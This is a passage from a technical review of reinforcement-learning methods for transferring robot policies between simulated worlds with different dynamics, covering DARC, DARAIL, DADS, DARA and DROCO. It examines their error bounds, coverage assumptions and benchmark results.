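Guo and colleagues tested DARC on the opposite case, in which the practice robot has the dead joint, and on changes in gravity and density. DARC's policies did well in the practice world but often much worse in the reference world. When the practice half cheetah had the dead joint, DARC scored 6,995 in the practice world and 4,133 in the reference world, while a policy trained directly in the reference world scored 8,543. When the reference world's gravity was 1.5 times normal, DARC's score fell from 4,897 in the practice world to 653 in the reference world.

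Their explanation, as noted earlier, is that DARC only makes the policy's practice-world trajectories look right, and these change when the policy moves. They support this with their bound on DARC's loss. If the reference world's best policy relies on differences between the worlds, the bound has three terms:

- 2 × R_max × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the best policy's trajectories in the two worlds
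- the difference between the best policy's action probabilities and DARC's, summed over the steps and multiplied by the largest correction
- 2 × R_max × √(ε/2), as in DARC's own theorem

The first two terms have no upper limit, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the error "cannot be trivially bounded". This does not prove that the error is large, since a policy's loss in return cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns.

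Guo and colleagues observe that DARC learns an arbitrary command for the dead joint, which does harm once the joint works. A correction with exact ratios should prevent this, because it penalises any non-zero command to a joint that works in only one of the worlds. The drop from 6,995 to 4,133 therefore suggests that the estimated correction was also too weak or too inaccurate. Multiplying it by 1.5 or 2 usually narrowed the gap between the two worlds in their tests, but lowered the score in the reference world.

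### DARAIL: imitating DARC's own trajectories

To reproduce DARC's practice-world trajectories in the reference world, DARAIL (domain adaptation and reward augmented imitation learning) takes these steps:

1. DARC trains a policy in the practice world, and DARAIL records 20 of its trajectories there.
2. The new policy acts in the practice world. Once every 100 steps it also acts in the reference world, where DARAIL records transitions but no rewards.
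3. DARC's two classifiers use these transitions to estimate ρ = p_reference(s' | s, a) / p_practice(s' | s, a).
4. A discriminator learns to separate DARC's pairs of successive states from the new policy's. The new policy's pairs carry the weight ρ, so that practice data can stand in for reference data.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the new policy, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

The discriminator sees no actions, because copying DARC's actions would only reproduce DARC's policy. If D is its estimated probability that a pair came from DARC, its loss is:

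loss = − [average of log D(s, s') over DARC's trajectories] − [average of ρ × log(1 − D(s, s')) over the new policy's practice data]

The new policy's reward mixes the imitation reward, −log(1 − D), with the task's true reward:

reward = (1 − ρ) × imitation reward + ρ × true reward

Guo and colleagues model this on the *doubly robust* estimator from off-policy evaluation, which takes a predicted reward and adds ρ times the difference between the true reward and the prediction. It is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct, as long as it averages the predictions over the world of interest. DARAIL averages them over the practice world, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

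The box example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose again that the policy practises on the slippery floor and will later work on the demonstrator's floor. Let D be 0.9 for a success and 0.1 for a slip, so that the imitation rewards are 2.30 and 0.11. A successful push has ρ = 1.8 and gets 1.8 − 0.8 × 2.30, or −0.04. A slip has ρ = 0.2 and gets 0.8 × 0.11, or 0.08. A push therefore averages 0.02 and a drag 0.7, although pushing is the better choice on the demonstrator's floor. Using ρ × imitation reward alone would rank them correctly, with averages of 2.08 for a push and 1.64 for a drag.

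The method probably works on robots only because the weights are far from exact. In a simulator with little randomness, most transitions that are atypical of the reference world have a ratio close to zero. Guo and colleagues clip ρ to between 0.01 and 100, so the reward for such a transition is 99% imitation reward.

### DARAIL against simple weighting

Guo and colleagues also tested two simpler uses of the weights. *Reward weighting* multiplies each reward by ρ. *Loss weighting* multiplies each transition's contribution to the learning algorithm's losses by ρ, much as Tirinzoni and colleagues do. The table gives average scores, measured in the reference world except in the "DARC in practice" column. On the ant and the walker, the practice robot's joint failed 80% of the time instead of always, because DARC could not otherwise produce good trajectories to imitate.

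| Task | DARC in practice | DARC deployed | Reward weighting | Loss weighting | DARAIL | Trained in reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead joint in practice: half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 6,007 | 6,934 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Dead joint in practice: ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 1,463 | 2,753 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Dead joint in practice: walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,092 | 3,881 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
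| Dead joint in practice: reaching arm | −11.2 | −26.3 | −17.6 | −14.1 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| Gravity × 1.5: half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 2,718 | 3,576 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Gravity × 1.5: ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 1,712 | 2,396 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Gravity × 1.5: walker | 4,130 | 257 | 1,543 | 1,369 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Gravity × 1.5: reaching arm | −17.2 | −55.3 | −14.6 | −47.4 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARAIL has the highest average score of the transfer methods on all eight tasks, though its lead over loss weighting on the dead-joint half cheetah and arm is within the variation between runs. Extra reference-world data does not explain its advantage over DARC, because with 50,000 reference-world steps each, DARAIL scored 7,067 on the dead-joint half cheetah and DARC scored 4,037. DARAIL does depend heavily on the true reward, and a version without it scored only 525 on the walker in high gravity.

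Both simple weighting methods beat the deployed DARC policy on seven of the eight tasks, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did better. Weighting may have done poorly in their comparison partly because their tasks were well suited to DARC's reward correction. When Guo and colleagues used an intact practice robot and a broken reference robot, DARC's performance dropped little on deployment, and DARAIL performed about as well as DARC.

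Loss weighting had a higher average score than reward weighting in 18 of the 20 comparisons in Guo and colleagues' main settings. This fits the theory, since weighting a regression, unlike weighting the reward, corrects the distribution of next states. But loss weighting was more sensitive than DARAIL to the clipping range. It did well with a range of 0.01 to 100 and noticeably worse with wider or narrower ones.

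Multiplying weights over the last 10 or 50 steps gave worse results than using single-step weights, both for DARAIL and for reward weighting. Guo and colleagues limited the number of steps because the full product sometimes overflowed. On the half cheetah, 50 steps did worse than 10.

DARAIL's lead was less consistent in other settings. At half the normal gravity, loss weighting beat DARAIL on the walker (1,267 against 878) and on the arm (−7.1 against −12.2). On the ant, the DARC policy scored 2,058 when deployed, while DARAIL scored 990. DARC had scored only 348 in the training environment, so DARAIL had poor trajectories to imitate.

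Some of the published figures are also doubtful. DARAIL's half cheetah score at half gravity is 5,485 in one table and 4,093 in another, and loss weighting's 4,896 lies between them. The ant's average scores for gravity × 1.5 and density × 0.5 are identical for DARC, DARAIL and loss weighting, which looks like a copying error.

### What DARAIL's error bound depends on

Guo and colleagues bound the gap in return between DARAIL and the reference world's best policy. The bound adds DARC's training error in the practice world to the error of the imitation stage, which includes this term:

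(6W + 1) × Δ × √( log(4/δ) / 2m )

W is the largest importance weight, Δ is the largest value the discriminator can output, m is the number of demonstrated state pairs, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. When W is 100, the term is 86 times as large as with equal dynamics, and offsetting this would take about 7,400 times as many demonstrations. Even if DARC's 20 trajectories supplied 1,000 independent state pairs each, the term would be about 6.3 × Δ at 95% confidence. The bounded error can never exceed 2 × Δ, so a bound of that size doesn't constrain it further.

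Guo and colleagues present a limit on W as a milder assumption than DARC's, but their proof also assumes that an ideal DARC policy earns as much in the practice world as the best policy earns in the reference world. A practice robot with a dead joint often can't earn that much. Their half cheetah earned 6,995 in the practice world, while an intact robot can earn 8,543.

### Weighting demonstrations by feasibility

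Weights can also measure how closely the learner can follow a demonstration. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, discard the demonstrator's actions and train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that takes the learner from one state to another. The learner then tries to retrace each demonstration with the predicted actions. The demonstration gets a feasibility score of 1 if the learner's states stay within a set average distance of the demonstrated ones, and the score falls steadily to 0 as the distance grows beyond that.

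A feasible demonstration may still be bad, so Cao and Sadigh multiply this score by an optimality score. The optimality score compares a demonstration's return with the highest return among feasible demonstrations that start nearby, so that a car isn't scored poorly just because it starts far from its goal. The method therefore requires each demonstration's return. It uses the combined score as a sampling probability rather than a loss weight, because large weights can cause numerical problems.

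In tests on a simulated swimmer and ant, only 1% of the 1,000 demonstrations were optimal and from the learner's own body. Half of the rest were suboptimal, and the other half came from a different body. The combined score outperformed GAIL and three other imitation methods, and removing either part of the score lowered performance. It also worked on a real robot arm restricted to three joints, with many demonstrations coming from the same arm using all seven.

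The inverse dynamics model can be hard to learn. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replace it with reinforcement learning. A policy starts from a demonstration's first state and gets a penalty at each step equal to its distance from the demonstrated state. The weight of the demonstration is:

weight = exp( ( −total discounted distance − C ) / σ )

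C is usually the lowest total distance in the data set, and σ controls how quickly weights fall as distance grows. With C = 2 and σ = 1, demonstrations with total distances of 2 and 5 get weights of 1 and 0.05. The discounting matters because a learner that strays early tends to stay far away for the rest of the run. On four simulated robots and a real arm, policies trained on the reweighted demonstrations earned higher returns than those trained with earlier methods.

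These scores don't require the two worlds' transition probabilities or products of ratios. But they only weight the demonstrations and don't correct them. With C set this way, the most feasible demonstration always gets a weight of 1, even if the learner can't follow it. In the maze with the longer wall, every demonstration might pass through a gap that no longer exists, and reweighting them would not produce a route around the wall.

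### Combining ratios from two worlds

AdaptDICE, the method in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, clones actions from the learner's own world, weighted by its blend of two ratios. Each ratio compares how often a state-action pair should appear in good behaviour with how often it appears in the recorded data:

w(s, a) = β × w_source(G(s), H(s, a)) + (1 − β) × w_learner(s, a)

G and H are learned functions that translate the learner's states and actions into those of the source world, so the two robots can have different bodies. β depends on the estimated errors of the two ratios. If the source ratio's error is 0.1 and the learner-world ratio's is 0.3, β is 0.75.

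The true ratio is unknown, so AdaptDICE substitutes its current learner-world estimate. The "error" of the learner-world ratio is then just its change since the previous update, so an estimate that has settled on a wrong value looks accurate and gains influence.

With one labelled expert trajectory, combining the ratios helped most on the half cheetah, where the average return was 4,171, against about −2 for either ratio alone. The five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,659. The combination also scored highest on three robot-arm tasks, but the learner-world ratio alone did better on the hopper (2,534 against 2,290) and the ant (3,922 against 3,673).

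## What must the two worlds and the data have in common?

The log-ratio correction and the importance weight both divide one transition probability by another, so both can fail when either probability is zero. If the demonstrator's floor were so rough that a pushed box never slipped, a slip on the learner's floor would get a correction of log(0/0.5), which is minus infinity. If instead the learner's floor were so slick that the box slipped on every push, the learner's corrections would all be finite, but it would never see a successful push.

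### Two conditions that sound alike

The rough floor and the slick floor violate different conditions. The *finite-penalty condition* requires every transition possible in the practice world to be possible in the reference world. Without it, the average correction for some actions is minus infinity. The *reach condition* is the converse, requiring every transition possible in the reference world to be possible in the practice world. Without it, the behaviour that works best in the reference world may be impossible in the practice world.

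| Push succeeds, reference | Push succeeds, practice | Finite-penalty condition | Reach condition | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | holds | holds | −0.51 |
| 100% | 50% | fails | holds | −∞ |
| 90% | 0% | holds | fails | −2.30 |
| 100% | 0% | fails | fails | −∞ |

Eysenbach and colleagues assume the reach condition for DARC. Their reason is that if it failed, the best policy for the reference world might involve behaviour that is impossible in practice. They add that the converse need not hold, although the KL divergence they minimise is finite only if the policy avoids transitions that are impossible in the reference world. In the DYNAIL paper, Liu and colleagues assume the finite-penalty condition. Yet the two papers write their assumptions in almost the same way:

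p_target(s' | s, a) > 0 implies p_source(s' | s, a) > 0

Liu and colleagues cite the DARC paper as a precedent. But "target" means the reference world in DARC and the practice world in DYNAIL, so the same line expresses opposite requirements in the two papers.

Neither condition has to hold everywhere. The obstacle in DARC's grid experiment violates the finite-penalty condition, and the resulting penalty led the agent to go around it. The objective only requires that some policy avoid infinite penalties, as the detour does.

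Similarly, the reach condition matters only for transitions that a good policy would use. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their half cheetah task with an obstacle breaks their assumption, because the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in the reference world. DARC succeeded anyway, probably because a robot running forwards never touches the obstacle and so doesn't need to practise bouncing.

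Liu and colleagues use the same task with the obstacle in the learner's world, which is the practice world. Bouncing is then possible only there, so the task also breaks DYNAIL's assumption. The violation probably helps in this case, because the correction penalises bounces, which never happen in the demonstrator's world.

### Why deterministic simulators break both conditions

In a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. If that state is the same in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and the correction is zero. If it differs even in the last decimal place, each world's next state is impossible in the other. Both conditions then fail, and the correction is minus infinity.

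When a joint is disabled, a torque that turns it on the intact robot does nothing on the damaged one, so only a torque of exactly zero has the same effect on both. A maximum-entropy policy chooses from a continuous range of torques and picks exactly zero with probability zero. Taken literally, DARC's objective is therefore minus infinity for every such policy and can't be used to rank them.

The finite numbers that the methods use come from smoothing and clipping. If two next states lie a distance d apart, and noise with standard deviation σ blurs both, the average of the ideal correction is:

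−d² / (2σ²)

This ignores the noise that DARC also adds to the state and action. With DARC's σ of 1, the penalty is 0.005 for a gap of 0.1, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 4.5 for a gap of 3. The correction now measures how far apart the two robots end up, and its size depends on the units. Unless the code rescales its inputs, the penalty for a gap in degrees would be about 3,300 times the penalty for the same gap in radians. Penalising distance is sensible, which may be why the methods work on simulated robots, but the derivation does not justify the size of the penalty.

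The choice of clipping limit is just as arbitrary. Liu and colleagues considered limits of 5, 10 and 20 for DYNAIL's correction and chose 5. If the reference floor is the rough one, where a push never slips, the average correction for a push on the learner's floor would be −2.15 with a limit of 5 and −9.65 with a limit of 20.

Eysenbach and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs "sufficiently stochastic" practice dynamics. They suggest adding noise to the practice world or combining several practice worlds. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumption may fail in deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, the physics engine used in many of these robot experiments. Besides clipping, they recommend tuning a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too sharply.

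Adding noise to the practice world can repair only the reach condition. The practice robot then sometimes lands where the reference robot would, but it also reaches many next states that a deterministic reference robot never could. Repairing the finite-penalty condition takes noise in the reference world, which a designer may not be able to change. Adding noise to the classifiers' inputs helps with both conditions because it blurs the data from both worlds.

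### What the data show about an action that nobody demonstrated

Even when both conditions hold, the classifiers need examples from both worlds. DYNAIL's only information about the demonstrator's world is the recorded demonstrations. Liu and colleagues defend this restriction because an environment is much harder to store than a set of demonstrations. ODIRL also lets the learner act occasionally in the demonstrator's world, so its classifiers have examples of the learner's choices there.

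Suppose every demonstration shows pushing, and the learner tries dragging the box with the rope. DYNAIL then has drags from the learner's floor and none from the demonstrator's. Both ideal classifiers assign every drag to the learner with probability 1, so both logits are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. Real networks give finite logits, which might be −9 for the transition and −7 for the state-action pair, making the correction −2. They might also be the other way round, making it +2. The true correction is 0, but the data can't determine it.

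At η = 1, the error would hardly matter, because DYNAIL's discriminator has the same gap in its data. Its logit for a drag can fall to −20, while the correction can add at most 5. The learner therefore avoids the rope simply because nobody demonstrated it, even if the rope works equally well in both worlds.

With ODIRL, the learner can also try the rope on the demonstrator's floor. After enough attempts on both floors, the classifiers can learn that drags succeed 70% of the time on each and that the correction should be zero. This works only for situations that the learner's policy reaches in the demonstrator's world. It also leaves the reward for dragging unknown. The demonstrator may have avoided the rope because pushing works better or because the rope scratches the box, and the learner cannot tell which from trials of the dynamics.

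### When practice cannot produce the right transitions

Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, study transfer when the reach condition fails. They call the condition *full support* and its failure *deficient support*. Under full support, they bound the difference between a policy's performance in the two worlds by:

γ × r_max / (1 − γ)² × √( 2 × average of KL( p_reference ‖ p_practice ) )

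Here r_max is the largest reward for a step, and the average is taken over the policy's path in the reference world. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from DARC's penalty. On the slick practice floor, where pushes never succeed, DARC's penalty for a push is only 2.30, but the divergence in this bound is infinite. The bound may therefore guarantee nothing even when DARC's penalty is finite.

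To handle deficient support, Le Pham Van and colleagues add a term that multiplies the probability of each missing next state by the size of the return expected from it, so a missing transition matters more if it leads somewhere very good or very bad. Another term covers the next states that both worlds can produce. As printed, this term takes the absolute value after integrating the difference in probability, so it would be zero for any two bell curves that cover the whole line. The absolute value presumably belongs inside the integral.

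Their method, DADS, changes the practice data before applying DARC's correction. It first *skews* the data, by sampling each practice transition with a probability proportional to:

( p_reference / p_practice )^( 1 / (1 + μ) )

DARC's two classifiers supply the ratio. At μ = 0, skewing is ordinary importance weighting, and a larger μ keeps the sample closer to the original data. Suppose a learner practises on the slippery floor for later use on the demonstrator's floor. At μ = 1, the setting in the experiments, skewing raises the success rate of the sampled pushes from 50% to 75%, partway to the demonstrator's 90%.

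Skewing can't add a success if the practice data contain none. DADS therefore *extends* the data with a technique called MixUp, which blends a practice transition x with a reference transition y:

λ × x + (1 − λ) × y

The blend covers the state, action, reward and next state together, because two worlds with continuous states hardly ever produce the same state and action. The random number λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends resemble one of the two original transitions. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge that some blends may be impossible in the reference world, and they skew before blending so that fewer implausible practice transitions enter the mixture. A second pair of classifiers then computes the reward correction between the modified data and the reference data.

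The DADS experiments used four simulated robots, with different random noise in each world's next states. They varied how much the two noise distributions overlapped and ran each method with five random seeds. With a large overlap, the methods did not differ greatly. As the overlap shrank, DARC and importance weighting did significantly worse, while DADS did best in most cases. On the walker, removing either skewing or MixUp lowered the return, and removing MixUp hurt most at medium and small overlaps.

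Fine-tuning was the strongest competitor. DADS beat it in nine of twelve cases. The other three were all on the half cheetah, where the two methods were level at large and medium overlaps and fine-tuning did better at the small one. Le Pham Van and colleagues suggest that the half cheetah suits fine-tuning because its runs never end in a fall.

These tests do not isolate the reach condition. When two noise distributions overlap only partly, each world has outcomes that the other lacks, so the finite-penalty condition fails too. On the walker, the noise was only a few hundredths of a unit. If the DARC baseline kept its usual input noise with a standard deviation of 1, its classifiers could barely have detected the difference between the worlds. Its poor results might then come more from excessive smoothing than from missing transitions.

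### Stopping where the demonstrations give no guidance

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the learner give up when coverage is missing. The learner has demonstrations with actions from the demonstrator's world and state-only recordings of the same expert in the learner's world. For example, a driving company might have full logs from its own cars but only dashcam footage from a new city. The learner does not practise in its own world or estimate that world's dynamics.

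The algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest for policies that always choose the same action in a given state:

1. It starts from a fixed class of policies and keeps those that reproduce every demonstrated action.
2. It chooses one of these policies to act.
3. It chooses a few others as *validators*. Most of the time, the validators have to disagree with the acting policy at least as early as any other remaining policy would on the state-only recordings.
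4. The acting policy runs until a validator would choose a different action, and then it stops.

Suppose the demonstrations come from a dry floor and the new floor has wet patches. Both "always push" and "push on dry floor, drag on wet floor" fit the demonstrations. If the learner acts on one policy and uses the other as a validator, it pushes until it reaches a wet patch and then stops.

The method has to satisfy two requirements. *Completeness* means that the learner rarely stops in the demonstrator's world, and *soundness* means that before it stops in the new world, it does almost as well as the expert would. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small allowance for computational error, SeqRejectron guarantees:

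share of runs that stop in the demonstrator's world ≤ Z / m

extra cost before stopping in the new world ≤ C_max × ( t + √( 2tZ / n ) + 3Z / n )

There are m demonstrations and n state-only recordings. C_max is an upper limit on the cost of a run, and t is a tolerance the user chooses. Z grows roughly in proportion to 1/t and to the logarithm of the number of policies in the class.

Neither bound contains a measure of how much the dynamics differ, and neither requires the finite-penalty or reach condition. Both require a lot of data, however. For a class of a million policies, with t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 1,950, so keeping the stopping rate in the demonstrator's world below 5% takes about 39,000 demonstrations. With the same number of state-only recordings, the bound on the extra cost is still as high as 35% of C_max.

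Overlap also affects the bound on how often the learner stops in the new world. The bound adds the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's state trajectories in the two worlds, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In a deterministic simulator, a small change in the physics can make every trajectory slightly different. The distance is then near 1, and the bound allows the learner to stop in every run. The paper acknowledges that a large shift can cause this.

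Soundness also compares the learner only with the expert's policy in the new world. If that policy keeps pushing on a slippery floor where dragging works better, a learner can satisfy the requirement by pushing just as often. The method protects against misidentifying the expert's action, but it does not adapt the expert's choices to the new dynamics.

For policies that choose actions at random, SeqRejectron measures the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ √( p(a) × q(a) ), between the acting policy's action probabilities and each validator's at every step. It stops when the running total for any validator exceeds a threshold. If the acting policy pushes 80% of the time and a validator 50%, each step adds about 0.051, so with a threshold of 0.5 the learner stops at the tenth step.

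The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm and 30 demonstrations per environment, far too few for the theorem to apply. When the learner stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the gap between the unaided learner and the expert this handover closed. The threshold was chosen using only the demonstrator's world.

| Environment | Change in the new world | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the demonstrator's world |
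|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The expert's skill after the handover accounts for much of this improvement. Choosing the validators carefully clearly mattered only on the pendulum. Elsewhere, a random committee of policies or a simple vote did about as well. The validators' ability to disagree in unfamiliar states mattered more. On the two-legged walker, validators trained to disagree with the acting policy on the state-only recordings closed 51% of the gap, while near-copies of the acting policy closed 16%.

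The method also relies on the new dynamics leading to unfamiliar states. With motors at 60% of normal torque, or with wind, it closed only 11–14% of the walker's gap. After a single shove at the start of a run, it closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those in the demonstrations. A transition classifier instead checks for a familiar state and action with an unexpected result, so it could in principle detect a change in dynamics before the learner reaches an unfamiliar state.

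### The correction in fixed data sets

DARC collects reference-world data with its current policy, so the data's coverage follows the policy as it improves. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) extends the correction to offline learning, where no new data can be collected, using a small data set from the reference world and a large one from the practice world. It trains DARC's two classifiers on these data sets, adds the correction to the recorded practice rewards, pools all the data and runs an existing offline algorithm.

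Liu and colleagues assume that both worlds are deterministic because a finite data set can never reproduce random dynamics exactly, so even data from the right world would show a mismatch. But the derivation then adds a log-ratio that is infinite wherever the two worlds differ. DARA keeps the correction finite by limiting its size to 10.

In one of their illustrations, an ant's back leg can swing through only half its usual range in the reference world. Over a recorded run from the practice world, the correction computed from the estimated ratio penalised positions outside the reduced range, as intended. It also gave bonuses to positions inside that range, where the dynamics are the same in both worlds and the exact correction would be zero.

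The main experiments changed the robots' body mass or added noise to their joints. Liu and colleagues compared training on all the reference data, on a tenth of it, and on that tenth plus the practice data, with and without the correction. The table gives their results for robots with altered body mass, using conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. Scores are again on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data come from training such a policy, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs.

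| Task | All reference data | A tenth | A tenth + practice data | The same, with DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.7 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Walker, medium | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker, replay | 26.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

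The correction raised the score in all six cases, and in three of them it made up for the loss of nine tenths of the reference data. On the walker with medium data, though, nearly all of the gain came from the extra practice data rather than from the correction. With replay data, leaving out the practice data gave better results than correcting them.

The choice of offline algorithm also mattered. With BCQ, which stays close to actions in the data, the correction added only 0.2 to 2 points on the walker with altered mass. BEAR scored 96.3 on the hopper with all the medium-expert data, but 1.2 with a tenth of that data plus DARA. Across all the tests, DARA beat fine-tuning in 67 comparisons and lost in 13.

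Liu and colleagues also compared using classifiers to estimate the correction with using the ratio of two fitted dynamics models. The two methods performed similarly on the hopper, so classifiers may have an advantage only on robots with more complex states.

DARA's clearest practical advantage is that it doesn't need rewards from the reference world. Liu and colleagues relied on this with a real four-legged robot, which could not measure its own position and so recorded no rewards. They trained policies on corrected simulator data and ran them on the robot with stairs in its way. The correction increased the average distance covered by 59% with medium-quality data and by 22–23% with two better data sets.

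### How DARA compares with later methods

Later comparisons are much less favourable to DARA. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four robots, with a tenth of the standard reference data and about a million practice transitions. The practice robots had one or two joints restricted, in most cases to about a hundredth of their normal range. The table shows average scores over four data qualities, with five random seeds for each.

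| Robot | Pooled data, IQL | DARA | BOSA | IGDF | OTDF | DROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 40.2 | 41.5 | 48.1 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| Hopper | 41.0 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41.5 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Walker | 61.7 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Ant | 88.5 | 90.2 | 52.6 | 94.6 | 85.6 | 94.1 |
| Average | 57.8 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 69.1 |

DARA's average is almost the same as IQL's. The tests of DmC and LoDADA also found almost no average benefit from the correction. All three comparisons used DARA's cautious default settings, or results obtained with them, which may have made the correction too weak to matter.

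The direction of the shift probably contributed to the poor results in the tests by Qiao and colleagues. They used damaged robots for practice and intact ones as the reference, and DARC's policies also transferred badly in that arrangement. An intact joint can move to positions that a nearly locked one can't reach, so the reach condition fails. A reward correction can mark the practice data as atypical but can't add the movements missing from it.

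BOSA, IGDF and OTDF filter the practice data instead of changing the reward. BOSA updates its value estimates only with transitions that are likely enough under a model of the reference dynamics. IGDF trains a scoring function to distinguish true reference-world next states from practice-world next states paired with the same reference states and actions. It then discards the practice transitions with low scores and, among the rest, gives more weight to those with higher scores. OTDF is the optimal-transport method from the LoDADA comparison.

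Filtering helped on the hopper with expert data, where the practice data were misleading. The filtering methods, OTDF and BOSA, scored 97.0 and 94.8, against 62.6 for pooling and 59.1 for DARA. Filtering hurt on the walker with a mixture of medium and expert data, where the practice data were useful. OTDF scored 63.1 and BOSA 35.1, against 95.4 for pooling and 85.3 for DARA.

DROCO, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose, changes how the algorithm values the next state. It trains several models of the reference dynamics on the small reference data set. For each practice transition, every model predicts where the same action would have led in the reference world. If V is the estimated return from a state, the practice transition's label is:

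reward + γ × [ V(recorded next state) − β × ( V(recorded next state) − lowest V among the predictions ) ]

Suppose the recorded next state has a value of 10 and three models predict states with values of 9, 8 and 6. At β = 1, DROCO uses 6, and at β = 0.5 it uses 8. Unlike DARA, DROCO accounts for how much a difference in dynamics affects the return. If the models predict a different next state with the same value, DROCO leaves the label unchanged, whereas an exact log-ratio correction would still penalise the transition. DROCO's training loss also reduces the influence of very large errors in the practice data.

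DROCO scored highest on 9 of the 16 tasks, and its total score was 14% higher than OTDF's. However, it needs models of the reference dynamics, and its theory again assumes coverage. The guarantee against overestimating returns holds if the set of next states it considers includes every next state possible in the reference world. Qiao and colleagues concede that a handful of predictions cannot ensure this, and that models trained on so little data tend to overfit.

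Qiao and colleagues mainly criticize earlier methods, including DARA, for dealing only with the mismatch between the two data sets and ignoring changes after deployment, such as wear on a robot's joints. They trained IGDF on the hopper with all the reference data and restricted the robot's joints during testing. IGDF's score fell by 41% under a medium restriction and by 72% under a severe one. The losses were larger when they used only a tenth of the reference data.

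They then compared DROCO with IGDF and OTDF, but not with DARA, under such changes. On the half cheetah with expert data, a mild joint restriction lowered DROCO's score by 19% and the scores of IGDF and OTDF by more than half. DROCO was less robust to changes in the robot's body shape, which were absent from its practice data. A mild change of shape lowered its score by 42%, compared with 62% for OTDF and 79% for IGDF.

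## Does a corrected reward still say what the demonstrator wanted?

The demonstrator's reward, r, describes what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The corrected reward, f, is r plus the log-ratio correction, and a learner that trains on f produces trajectories that look like the demonstrator's. The resulting policy can imitate the demonstrator closely and still collect less reward under r than the learner could have.

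Kang and colleagues blur this distinction in ODIRL by presenting f as the reward of a "surrogate expert" who would complete the demonstrator's task in the learner's environment, though they acknowledge that no such expert exists. But an expert who shared the demonstrator's aims would have the reward r, not f, whatever the dynamics.

### A safe action that looks better than it is

Suppose there is no rope, and the learner can either push the box or leave it alone for a guaranteed reward of 0.2. Leaving the box alone works the same way on both floors, so its correction is zero. A push is worth 0.9 on the demonstrator's floor and 0.5 on the learner's, so pushing is better on both.

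| Reward used in training | Push | Leave the box | Chance that a maximum-entropy learner pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Corrected reward | −0.011 | 0.2 | 45% |

The correction lowers the learner's average true reward from 0.37 to 0.33. A learner that always takes the action with the higher average would lose more. It would switch from always pushing to never pushing, and its average reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

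*Potential-based shaping*, the kind of change that AIRL's h is meant to absorb, leaves the best policy unchanged under all dynamics. It adds γ × Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for some function Φ of the state, and successive terms cancel over a run. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem by Ng and colleagues (1999) that shaping is the only kind of change with this property.

If the run ends after one choice, and Φ is zero at the end of a run, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(start), to pushing the box and to leaving it. The correction adds −0.511 to pushing and nothing to leaving, so it is not a shaping term. It is harmless only in special cases, such as the archery task, where the KL divergence between the worlds is the same for every action.

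### Why staying close to the demonstrations may still pay

The example assumes that the learner knows r, but an imitator has only an estimate. Demonstrations provide little information about situations the demonstrator rarely met. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed world identifies a reward only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes on events that the optimal policy never produces.

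Rare events cause a similar problem. Suppose a slip reduces the reward by 0.6 because the box hits a wall. On the demonstrator's floor, where one push in ten slips, this penalty lowers the value of a push from 0.9 to 0.84. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would then push 65.5% of the time instead of 66.8%. A thousand recorded choices could not reliably distinguish these two rates, because the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. On the learner's floor, the same penalty lowers the value of a push from 0.5 to 0.2, which is no better than leaving the box alone.

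A learner that avoids pushing therefore has some protection against a penalty that the demonstrations barely reveal. If the penalty for a slip is greater than 0.6, the learner is right to avoid pushing. But the correction depends only on how the outcome probabilities differ, so it is −0.511 whether a slip is harmless or ruins the box.

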